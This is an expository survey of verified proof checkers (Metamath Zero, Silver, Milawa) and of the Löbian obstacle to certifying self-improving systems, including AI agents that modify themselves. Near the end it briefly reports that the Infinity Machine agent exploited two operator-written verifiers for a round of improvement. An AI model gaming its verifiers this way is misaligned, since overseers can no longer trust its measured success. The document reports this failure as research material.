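Norman Megill developed Metamath in 1990, and its main library has more than 30,000 proofs in set theory. Its one basic operation is to substitute expressions for the variables of a theorem, and people have written 17 checkers for it. But it treats a formula as a string of symbols, so its soundness depends on the user's notation being unambiguous. Suppose a user writes implications without brackets and adopts the usual axiom p → q → p, meaning p → (q → p). A proof can then also use the axiom as (p → q) → p. Substituting a false formula F for both variables gives (F → F) → F, and since F → F is provable, so is F.

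1. With F for both p and q, the axiom gives the string F → F → F.
2. With F for p and F → F for q, it gives F → F → F → F.
3. Metamath can also read the second string as "F → F → F implies F". By modus ponens with the first string, F follows.

The main library avoids this by using brackets, but the checkers do not require them. Metamath Zero stores formulas as trees, so the formula in step 2 is F → ((F → F) → F), and modus ponens does not apply.

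Metamath has no separate notion of a definition, so a user defines a symbol by adding an axiom about it. Only one of the 17 checkers tests whether such axioms are harmless. In Metamath Zero, definitions are abbreviations that a proof can unfold.

### The logic

Metamath Zero is a framework for many-sorted first-order logic. Every expression has a sort, such as formula or number, and there are no function types like those of HOL. The user declares the sorts, symbols and axioms, even modus ponens, which infers b from a → b and a.

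One kind of proof step applies an axiom or an earlier theorem after replacing its variables with expressions. For example, modus ponens derives b from a → b and a. Replacing a with 0 < x and b with 1 < x gives a step that derives 1 < x from 0 < x → 1 < x and 0 < x. The checker only compares patterns and has no built-in rules for implication. The other two kinds of step use a hypothesis of the theorem or unfold a definition.

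The axiom p → (for all x, p) is correct only if p does not contain x. Otherwise, it would imply that if x is 0, every number is 0. The declaration of an axiom therefore lists the variables that each formula in it may contain, and the checker enforces this. For speed, it enforces a slightly stricter rule than necessary, but Carneiro notes that the same theorems remain provable.

### Statements in one file, proofs in another

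A Metamath Zero development consists of a readable file that states the axioms, definitions and theorems, and a binary file that contains the proofs. Nobody has to read or trust the binary file, which may add its own definitions and lemmas but no axioms.

Carneiro gives the example of a competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The organiser writes the statement file, anyone may submit a proof file, and the checker has to be reliable even if some entrants cheat. The statement file has to define the natural numbers and exponentiation, but not the modular forms that a proof would use. Theorems make up 99.27% of the formal content of Metamath's main library. Lean's comparator enforces a similar separation, although Lean allows statements and proofs in the same file.

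The statement file can also leave a definition open and list equations that it must satisfy, which is convenient for recursive functions. For example, the length of a list is 0 if the list is empty and otherwise one more than the length of the rest. However, if the equations miss a case, the proof file can define that case arbitrarily, so the reader has to check that the equations cover every case.

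### Why checking takes nearly linear time

The checker runs through the proof file once, following simple instructions. It keeps a stack of expressions and proved formulas, and a numbered list of saved ones. To derive b → a from the hypothesis a, for example, the file makes it do the following:

1. Record a as a hypothesis.
2. Build the formula b → a and save it.
3. Build a → (b → a), reusing the saved formula for the right half.
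4. Apply the axiom p → (q → p). The checker compares this pattern with the formula from step 3 and marks that formula as proved.
5. Apply modus ponens with b → a as the conclusion. The checker finds both premises among the proved formulas and marks b → a as proved.

The proof file supplies every substitution and intermediate formula, so the checker never searches. The program that writes the file arranges for each expression to be built only once, so the checker can test whether two expressions are equal by comparing their memory addresses instead of reading them symbol by symbol. If a badly made file builds an expression twice, the comparison fails and the checker may reject a valid proof, but this does not make it accept an invalid one.

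Checking each use of a theorem requires reading its statement. If the proof has length n and the longest statement has length m, checking takes time at most proportional to m · n. This is much worse than n only if a theorem's statement is about as long as the whole file and the proof uses it repeatedly. Carneiro could construct such a case but considers it unrealistic. Lean and Rocq have no comparable bound, because their kernels may have to run a long computation to check a single short step.

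The Metamath Zero checker verifies Metamath's main library, a 34 MB file, in 195 milliseconds on one thread of a 3.9 GHz Intel processor. On the same kind of machine, the fastest Metamath checker takes 927 milliseconds and the reference implementation takes about 8 seconds. The comparison favours Metamath Zero because translating the library into its format adds information and rearranges the proofs for faster checking. The translator also leaves Metamath's definitions as axioms, so this run does not show that they are harmless.

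The checker has 730 lines of C, less than half the length of Milawa's kernel, and it runs as a separate program. A memory error in the proof assistant therefore cannot corrupt it as long as the operating system keeps their memory separate.

### A processor described with whole numbers

Carneiro wants to prove that the checker's executable file accepts only statement files whose theorems are provable. This requires a formal model of the processor that runs the file. Carneiro chose to model the x86 instruction set because it is stable, whereas processors' internal circuits are secret and change often. Another reason is that people distribute executable files.

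The model uses Peano arithmetic, which is only about natural numbers, so everything else has to be encoded as a number. The pair (a, b) becomes

(a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b,

which gives each pair a different number. For example, (1, 2) becomes 8. The empty list is 0, and any other list is one more than the code of the pair made up of its first element and the rest. Finite sets, functions and the state of a whole computer follow in the same way.

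A state consists of the registers, flags and memory, and the model defines when one state can follow another:

1. The processor has not raised an error.
2. Some bytes at the address in the instruction pointer are in memory and executable.
3. These bytes decode to an instruction.
4. The new state is the result of moving the instruction pointer past those bytes and carrying out the instruction.

Carneiro's model covers about 89 of roughly 1,500 x86 instructions. It defines no next state for the others, so a correctness proof has to show that the program never reaches one. Carneiro started from an existing formal model of x86, in which he found a few minor bugs. His model also covers the format of Linux executables and records everything the program has read and written.

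Carneiro also defined Metamath Zero itself in Peano arithmetic, from the characters of a statement file to the rules of proof. The goal is then to show that there is a program v such that, for every statement file s and proof file p,

if v accepts s and p when run on the x86 model, then s is provable.

This is a claim of faithfulness, so neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's rules out a proof in Peano arithmetic. The proof has to name a particular executable v, and an experimental command makes the checker print a string defined in the files. The checker could therefore check the proof and then print the verified executable.

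### How much of this exists

To write v, Carneiro created Metamath C, a programming language with its own compiler. The compiler is meant to produce a proof for each program it compiles, whereas CakeML's compiler was verified once for all programs. After generating the machine code, it decodes the bytes back into instructions, proves that the decoding is right, and then has to prove that the instructions do what the source program requires. Nobody has to trust the compiler's 29,000 lines of code. The type of a program's main function specifies what a successful run would prove. Carneiro's thesis defence slides include a program whose successful run would prove the Collatz conjecture, but its only instruction always fails, so no run succeeds.

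By the defence in June 2022, the project had progressed as follows.

| Part | September 2019 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast unverified checker | Working | Working |
| Definition of Metamath Zero in Peano arithmetic | Written | Written, with proofs that the open definitions can be filled |
| x86 model | Written | Written, with proofs that the open definitions can be filled |
| Statement that a correct checker exists | Written | Written |
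| Compiler for Metamath C | Not on the list | Mostly working |
| Proof that the bytes decode as intended | Not on the list | Generated automatically |
| Proof that a program meets its specification | Not on the list | Incomplete |
| Verified checker | To do | Waiting for the compiler |

In 2022, Metamath Zero had a small, fast checker and an exact statement of what it would mean for that checker to be correct, but no proof that it was. Milawa's kernel and Candle had been proved correct, though in HOL4, a much larger system.

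CakeML's correctness proof took about 14 hours to run. Carneiro projected that Metamath Zero's would run a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster, or in about half a second to a minute. No one can test the projection until that proof exists.

The projection is not absurd, because Metamath Zero can do long calculations without a larger kernel. Candle's developers extended the kernel for this, but Carneiro proves small lemmas in advance, such as all 256 sums of two hexadecimal digits, and a program outside the checker combines them, using a few steps per digit. Carneiro blames the size of Milawa's low-level proofs on a lack of such methods, and argues that a good logic should let a simple checker imitate any computation with only a constant-factor slowdown. Lemmas in Metamath Zero shorten later proofs without changing the checker, while each new level of Milawa needed a justification.

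### Silver, a verified processor

Even a finished proof about an x86 executable would assume that the processor matches the x86 model. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced this assumption with a proof. To do so, they built a new processor, Silver, and a new target for the CakeML compiler.

Silver is a simple 32-bit processor that carries out one instruction at a time. Its developers described the instruction set in HOL4 and then refined the description into a circuit, also a HOL4 function. The main difference is time. A program sees one instruction after another, but the circuit may have to wait many clock cycles for memory. Let Nextᵏ(s) be the state that the instruction set prescribes after k instructions from state s. The theorem about the circuit is, roughly,

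for every k there is an m such that the circuit's state after m clock cycles matches Nextᵏ(s).

A tool then translates the circuit into Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware, and proves that the translation behaves the same way as the circuit. The tool resembles the translator that produces CakeML code from HOL4 functions.

Silver has no operating system. Programs read their input from memory, and the team wrote and verified the machine code for input and output by hand. Combining the proofs gives a single theorem for each program. For a word-counting program, the theorem is that the circuit eventually halts and outputs the correct word count, or the beginning of it if the program runs out of memory. This holds if the input is at most about 5 MB, the right code and data are in memory at the start, and the memory and output device behave as specified.

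Proving the compiler's old assumptions immediately exposed mistakes. One assumption, about the alignment of addresses in memory, was inconsistent, so no machine could satisfy it. The compiler's main correctness theorem included this assumption and was therefore vacuous as stated. The team easily fixed the problem. The first programs also failed to start on Silver because the memory layout was slightly wrong. The old theorem had allowed this because it treated a failed start as running out of memory.

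The team ran Silver on a PYNQ-Z1 board, which has a chip with configurable circuits, and used it to run programs for word counting and sorting, a checker for OpenTheory proofs, and the CakeML compiler. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines took a few seconds. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours, compared with two to three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

The CLI stack of the late 1980s and early 1990s used Boyer and Moore's prover NQTHM to connect verified compilers to a verified processor, but its compilers could not run on that processor. Lööw and colleagues say their later stack is the first verified one able to run a realistic compiler.

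Carneiro deliberately stopped at the x86 model. He argues that most people don't own verified hardware, and that a sceptic who accepts a custom processor from a proof's author has a new reason to worry, since the author could have built in a back door. Metamath Zero is therefore meant to run on computers that sceptics already have. This seems right for checking a stranger's proof. Silver is more useful for people who build their own device and want to rule out design errors in it.

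### Trusting trust

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that reading source code cannot reveal. Compiler developers normally use an existing executable of the compiler to compile its next version. Suppose someone has tampered with that executable so that it does two things:

1. When it compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords, it inserts a back door.
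2. When it compiles a compiler, it inserts both of these behaviours into the result.

The source code of both programs can be perfectly clean, and every new version of the compiler will still be infected.

A theorem prover would be a good target for an infected compiler. Metamath Zero's checker is 730 lines of easily read C, but an infected C compiler could make it accept a particular false theorem. A determined sceptic could read the compiled form, which is about 1,500 lines of assembly. A verified executable would make this less necessary, since its correctness theorem would be about the bytes that run. But some other checker must check that theorem first, and an infected compiler may have produced that checker.

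CakeML's bootstrapping makes the attack harder because HOL4, rather than an ordinary compiler, compiles CakeML's source. An infected ML compiler could still corrupt HOL4, but it would have to recognise HOL4's kernel and make it accept a false equation about CakeML's code. Replaying the proof in a prover built with a different compiler would probably expose the false equation.

Bootstrappable, a community of projects that Carneiro discusses, starts from a program simple enough to check by hand, such as one that turns hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its members use that program to build an assembler, then a simple compiler, then a better one, and eventually the standard C compiler gcc. People have to read the source code at every stage. Carneiro hopes to introduce proofs early in such a chain so that people have less to read.

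The same problem exists in hardware. Lööw and colleagues used Vivado, an unverified commercial toolchain, to turn Silver's Verilog into a configuration for the chip. A version of Vivado tampered with in the way Thompson described could add a back door to a circuit even if its Verilog description is correct.

### What remains below every proof

A person still has to judge whether a specification matches what its author intended. In Metamath Zero, the specification includes the axioms, the x86 model and the definition of a provable file. The alignment assumption in CakeML's theorem shows that a specification can be wrong in a part that few people read. Running the system or proving that the assumptions can be satisfied exposes some of these errors.

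Below the specification, a proof about x86 rests on a model of the processor, while Silver's rests on assumptions about Vivado, the chip, the memory and the meaning of Verilog. Silver's developers used only a simple part of Verilog whose meaning is uncontroversial. Their laboratory setup also depended on a second, unverified processor running Linux, which loaded the memory and displayed the output. They regard this processor as a convenience that they could replace with something simpler.

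On an ordinary computer, other software can interfere too. Carneiro's 2019 talk points out that debuggers, firmware and programs with administrator rights can pause the checker, change its memory and resume it, and the checker cannot detect this. They could also change what the user sees on the screen.

A theorem about an idealised machine does not cover physical faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Carneiro considers such faults usually negligible but notes that a shorter run makes them less likely. A 195-millisecond check is also easy to repeat on several computers from different manufacturers, unlike Jitawa's five-day run.

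## What these systems show about the Löbian obstacle

By Löb's theorem, a consistent logic cannot prove, for every formula φ, that φ is true if it is provable. The table shows how the designers of each system dealt with this limit. Its last column gives the condition that a replacement, whether a new checker or a new version of a program, must meet.

| System | Logic that does the proving | What the theorem is about | Extra assumption | What a replacement must satisfy |
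|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa's switch command | Milawa's logic | A new proof checker | None | The original rules can prove whatever it accepts |
| HOL4 proof about Milawa | HOL4's logic | Milawa's logic, kernel and runtime | None | Same as above; the theorem covers every switch |
| Harrison's HOL Light proofs | HOL with a larger type; ordinary HOL | HOL; HOL without the axiom of infinity | The larger type; none | No replacement mechanism |
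| Soundness and consistency of inner HOL | HOL4's logic | The rules of HOL | A universe of sets, and an infinite set for consistency | No replacement mechanism |
| Candle | HOL4's logic | Candle's machine code | None | Developers extend the proof in HOL4 |
| MetaRocq | Rocq's logic | A type checker for most of Rocq's logic | Strong normalisation, and a guard test that behaves well | No replacement mechanism |
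| Lean4Lean (unfinished) | Lean's logic | A type checker for Lean | Several conjectures about Lean's rules | No replacement mechanism |
| Metamath Zero (unfinished) | Peano arithmetic | An executable proof checker | None | No replacement mechanism |
| One-step reflection principle | HOL4's logic | Inner HOL proofs of a given formula | One strongly inaccessible cardinal | Inner HOL proves it safe until its next replacement, and it keeps the same mechanism |
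| Model polymorphism | HOL4's logic | Inner HOL proofs that assume a tower of height t | A tower of height t + 1 | Inner HOL proves, for every t, that a tower of height t makes it safe for t updates |

Candle, Lean4Lean and Metamath Zero don't need a way around Löb's theorem, because their theorems are only that a fixed program follows the rules of a logic. The other systems use one of three methods:

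- The replacement may prove nothing new. This is Milawa's method.
- A stronger logic proves a weaker one sound or consistent. HOL4's logic does this for Milawa's logic, HOL with a larger type does it for ordinary HOL, and Rocq with the normalisation axiom does it for the inner copy of Rocq.
- One statement covers every height of a tower of assumptions. This is model polymorphism.

Two logics cannot use the second method on each other. Suppose S and T each prove the other's reflection principle.

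1. S proves that T is consistent, which is the reflection principle for ⊥.
2. That proof is a finite object, so T can check it and prove "S proves that T is consistent".
3. T also proves the reflection principle for S, so T concludes that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent.

Harrison (1995) reports in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* that the logicians Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy used this fact to rank logics. If T proves the reflection principle for S, then T is strictly stronger than S. A circle of provers can check one another's code, as Carneiro proposes, but it therefore cannot establish that all their logics are sound.

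### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

Let T be Milawa's logic, and suppose Milawa's kernel has switched to a new checker N. The kernel then accepts formulas for which nobody has written out a proof in the original rules.

1. Before the switch, T proved the fidelity claim: if N accepts x, the conclusion of x is provable.
2. A user submits an x whose conclusion is φ, and N accepts it.
3. Running N on x is a calculation, so T can prove that N accepts x. With the fidelity claim, T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝).
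4. The kernel adds φ to its list of theorems.

The kernel has in effect applied the rule

from T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝), accept φ.

The switch command also allows every use of this rule. Someone who has a T-proof of Prov(⌜φ⌝) can define a new checker that accepts φ and everything the current checker accepts. The new checker's fidelity claim follows from that proof and the current checker's fidelity claim.

Harrison calls this a reflection rule and says it adds no theorems if the logic is 1-consistent. This means that whenever the logic proves "there is an n with property P", and a program can test for P, such an n really exists. Prov(⌜φ⌝) has this form, because it means that logic.proofp accepts some p as a proof of φ. So if T is 1-consistent and proves Prov(⌜φ⌝), then such a p exists and φ was already a theorem.

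Consistency alone does not stop the rule from accepting ⊥. Let T⁺ be T with the added axiom "T is inconsistent". If T is consistent, T⁺ is also consistent by Gödel's theorem, although its new axiom is false. Every T-proof is also a T⁺-proof, so T⁺ proves that it is itself inconsistent, meaning that ⊥ is provable in T⁺. The rule would then accept ⊥.

The HOL4 proof shows that Milawa's logic, unlike T⁺, proves only true statements. This includes its theorems about provability, so the rule is safe for every φ.

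T itself cannot prove this. The claim that the rule is safe for φ is the formula

Prov(⌜Prov(⌜φ⌝)⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝).

Without levels, the same formula would make Nuprl's rule inconsistent. If T proved the formula for φ = ⊥, then by Löb's theorem T would prove Prov(⌜⊥⌝), which states that T is inconsistent. But HOL4 proves that T is consistent and that whatever T proves is true, so T does not prove the formula for ⊥.

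Milawa has no levels, but Löb's theorem still limits it. The kernel can apply the reflection rule, but no installed checker can include the rule as a proof step. If a user writes a checker with a "reflect" step that derives φ from a proof of Prov(⌜φ⌝), the checker's fidelity claim implies the formula above for every φ. T therefore cannot prove the claim, and the kernel rejects the switch.

For the same reason, T cannot prove that Milawa's whole kernel, including the switch command, is faithful. Löb's theorem does not usually affect faithfulness, but it does when a kernel accepts φ because φ is provably provable. T can prove that each of the eleven levels is faithful because each is a fixed checker. To show that a switch is safe, Davis and Myreen needed the soundness of Milawa's logic, which HOL4 can prove and Milawa cannot.

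The rule that infers φ from Prov(⌜φ⌝) looks like the reflection principle Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ but is much weaker. Harrison (1996) points out in *Metatheory and reflection* that the difference lies in the hypotheses. Like Nuprl's rule, this one applies only when T has proved Prov(⌜φ⌝) without hypotheses. If it also applied under a hypothesis, a user could assume Prov(⌜φ⌝), derive φ, and so prove the reflection principle.

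### Conservative or sound

An extension of a logic is conservative if it proves nothing new that the old logic could already state. Fallenstein and Kumar contrast Milawa's requirement, that a new checker be conservative, with the requirement that it be sound. If N accepts x and φ is the conclusion of x, the two requirements are:

- Conservative: φ is provable by the original rules.
- Sound: φ is true.

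An exact copy of the current checker always meets the conservative requirement, because the claim is then only that what is provable is provable. But under this requirement the set of theorems never grows. Milawa's Level 11 proves exactly what Level 1 could prove with unlimited time and memory, and if the original logic had been unsound, every level would have been unsound too.

Under the sound requirement, an exact copy no longer passes automatically. Accepting it requires a proof of the reflection principle for the current logic, which by Löb's theorem that logic cannot prove without a further assumption. However, the requirement also allows a new checker to accept formulas that the old one could not. For example, a user could propose a checker for HOL with the extra axiom "HOL is consistent", which is not conservative because HOL cannot prove the axiom. HOL4 can prove that the axiom is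 true under the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

The sound requirement has two drawbacks that the conservative one avoids. First, Tarski's theorem rules out a single formula that expresses "φ is true" for every φ. The designers would have to use truth in a model instead, and Fallenstein and Kumar's model leaves out formulas about the universe μ itself. Second, the large cardinal assumption would be harder to see. In HOL4, a theorem that depends on a large cardinal includes that assumption as a hypothesis, but if a user relies on the cardinal to justify installing a checker, the resulting theorems lack the hypothesis.

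### Two small systems from 2026

Nada Amin has built small systems that follow each requirement. Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Level 0 is the user's program. The code that runs it is ordinary data at level 1, where the program can change it. The code that runs level 1 is data at level 2.

In one example, a program changes the interpreter to multiply when a number appears in the function position, so (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The system makes the change only if Lean accepts a proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one, so (+ 1 2) must still give 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. "Conservative" here describes program behavior, not which theorems are provable. A program can also change the policy that decides which modifications are acceptable, but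 only if that change passes the check one level up.

Amin's other system extends a logic and follows the sound requirement. Reservoir's *climber* describes a theory of propositional logic whose only connective is "implies". A language model proposes a new axiom scheme with a Lean proof that every instance is true. If Lean accepts the proof, the scheme joins the theory; otherwise the language model receives the error message and may try once more. A typical run adds schemes such as Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. This law is true, but a model with three truth values shows that the original theory cannot prove it.

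The package also includes a reflection principle for the original theory. Lean's proof that the original theory is sound justifies the new axioms Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, and the extended theory then proves the original one consistent. This is a small version of Turing's and Feferman's construction, but it is a weak test of the Löbian obstacle. The original theory has no rules about Prov, so showing that it cannot prove its own consistency is much easier than proving Gödel's theorem. The package's documentation describes it as a one-step skeleton and says that further steps would need a provability symbol for each level.

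In both systems, a program can revise its interpreter, its policy or its axioms, but not Lean itself, whose kernel checks the proofs. Both systems therefore resemble the simpler version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, whose replacement mechanism stays fixed, and they require no more trust than users already place in Lean.

### Is the price one modest assumption?

People who verify provers tend to see the obstacle as a small problem that they deal with once. Harrison saw nothing dubious in the larger type that his HOL Light proof assumes. The MetaRocq team argues that if strong normalisation failed, Rocq would have worse problems than a faulty checker. The HOL4 verification of Milawa needed no extra axiom. The operating system with a fixed mechanism needs only one inaccessible cardinal, in one theorem, however many versions follow.

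The LessWrong discussion *escaping the loebian obstacle* contains a more philosophical argument for the same conclusion. Suppose agent A builds agent B, which acts on proofs in a logic L. One participant argues that A can trust these actions as long as A itself believes, outside L, that L is sound, even if B does not believe this. Another objects that A then uses a larger system, L′, which consists of L and this belief. A can trust an agent that uses L but not one that uses L′, so it cannot trust itself. The reply is that A's belief is only about L, so A can ignore L′ when judging B's proofs in L.

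The reply works as long as B bases its actions on proofs in L. But if B wants to build agent C, it needs the soundness of L to conclude that C will act safely, and L cannot prove its own soundness. A could give B a fixed rule that allows it to build any agent that acts only on L-proofs and follows the same rule. This is the fixed replacement mechanism again, and it needs no tower of cardinals. If A wants to let B or C improve the rule, however, A has to judge reasoning that goes beyond L, and the obstacle returns. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether successors should be able to change the rule for approving further successors.

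Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Soares wanted a theory that allows this because, in their view, an agent has to reach true conclusions about the world from the work of successors whose thoughts it cannot predict. Milawa's guarantee is not enough for such an agent. If a new checker accepts "opening the valve is safe", the agent can conclude from the fidelity claim only that this sentence is provable, but it needs to know that the sentence is true. A mathematician who already believes Milawa's logic infers truth from provability without noticing, while an agent that acts only on proofs in T has to make that inference inside T.

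Fixed assumptions also have limits. A tower of cardinals covers only as many updates as its height, and model polymorphism does not work for goals such as "eventually press the button". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on what AI systems would need to improve themselves, says that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and it settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

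Another way to avoid trusting successors is to keep the old checker and have it check every successor's proofs. Lean's users do this with proofs by AI systems whose workings they don't understand. They don't have to predict what the AI system will prove, because the kernel checks each proof. But the successor must write out proofs that the old checker can handle, which can be impractical. For Milawa, Davis and Myreen report that attempts to construct a Level 1 proof about its evaluator failed with more than 25 GB of memory allocated.

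The evidence supports the engineers' view of theorem provers, where an extra assumption has caused little or no trouble. There is much less evidence about agents. Kumar and Fallenstein did not finish their robot, so nobody knows how much of a burden model polymorphism would be in a working system.

### What recent self-improving systems require instead

Most recent AI systems that modify themselves never meet the Löbian obstacle, because their designers do not ask for proofs about the modifications. For example, the *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent for research, has a kernel that runs tests to decide whether to adopt a change and rejects any change to its own files. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites its own tools and working methods. Lean checks the agent's mathematical proofs, so the agent cannot exaggerate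 its success, but Lean does not check a proof that the new tools are safe.

A Gödel machine is a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain that designers avoid such proofs because they are hard to obtain for systems that learn, since designers can measure those systems' performance only through noisy tests. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate and limit the total risk of error over a series of changes. In one short run on image recognition, their method adopted the first change and rejected the second.

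A guarantee of this kind avoids Löb's theorem, but it is weaker because it concerns a specified measure of performance. The valve agent needs to know that its successor will never flood the town, and tests cannot easily show that something will never happen. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of programs that manage and improve AI agents, lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as one of four open research directions.

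*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a different limit, with a formalisation in Lean. No procedure that always reaches a decision can accept every proposed update that is an improvement and reject every one that is not. This holds even if the procedure may use randomness and make errors with bounded probability. The limit disappears if the test of an update has a fixed length and there are finitely many proposals, because a program can then try them all.

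Stronger axioms, such as large cardinals, make more proofs available, but a checker that accepts only proved updates will still reject some good ones. The designers of the systems in the table all chose to reject some good replacements rather than accept bad ones. In Milawa, for example, a user cannot install a correct checker without a proof of its fidelity claim.

### Where false theorems have come from

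Past bugs suggest that the Löbian obstacle is a minor concern for provers. In 2006 Harrison divided the past errors in HOL systems into errors in the logic, such as an early rule that allowed definitions with stray type variables, and errors in the code, such as functions that failed to rename variables. He also mentions an announcement that a prover had solved an open problem, which turned out to be the result of a bug. The false Collatz disproof twenty years later was similar.

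Rocq's critical bugs were mostly programming errors and unforeseen interactions between features. Lean's soundness bugs in the summer of 2026 were faults in the kernel's code. ACL2's errors with metafunctions are particularly relevant because metafunctions let users extend the prover with verified programs. Those errors were in the code and rules for using metafunctions, not in the idea of trusting a proof about a program.

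None of these errors depended on an assumption about large infinite sets. A soundness proof for HOL without the axiom of infinity would have been enough to expose the faulty definition rule, and HOL can carry out that proof without any new axiom. So Gödel's theorem does not forbid the kind of self-verification that would have found the known bugs.

The *Infinity Machine* had a similar problem with tests. Its kernel relied on verifiers the operator wrote, and two of them were exploitable for a full round of improvement before the operator fixed them. The failure was in the definition of success and had nothing to do with self-reference.

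It is not surprising that few errors come from the logic in provers such as HOL4 and Lean, since their logics rarely change and people have studied them closely. A system that keeps adding axioms, as *climber* does, would run a greater risk of such errors. Harrison warned in 1995 that additions to provers which seem "obviously sound" are frequently not sound, which is a good reason to require a proof for each addition.

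Ordinary bugs also do more damage in a system that replaces itself. Suppose Milawa's first checker had contained a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof. Someone could have used it to prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything, and then switched to that checker. Correcting the first checker would not help after that, because the kernel would no longer be using it. Users would have to restart from the corrected kernel and replay every switch, and Jitawa takes five days to replay the whole chain. Rechecking the proofs also would not undo what an agent had already done because of a false theorem, such as opening a valve and causing a flood.
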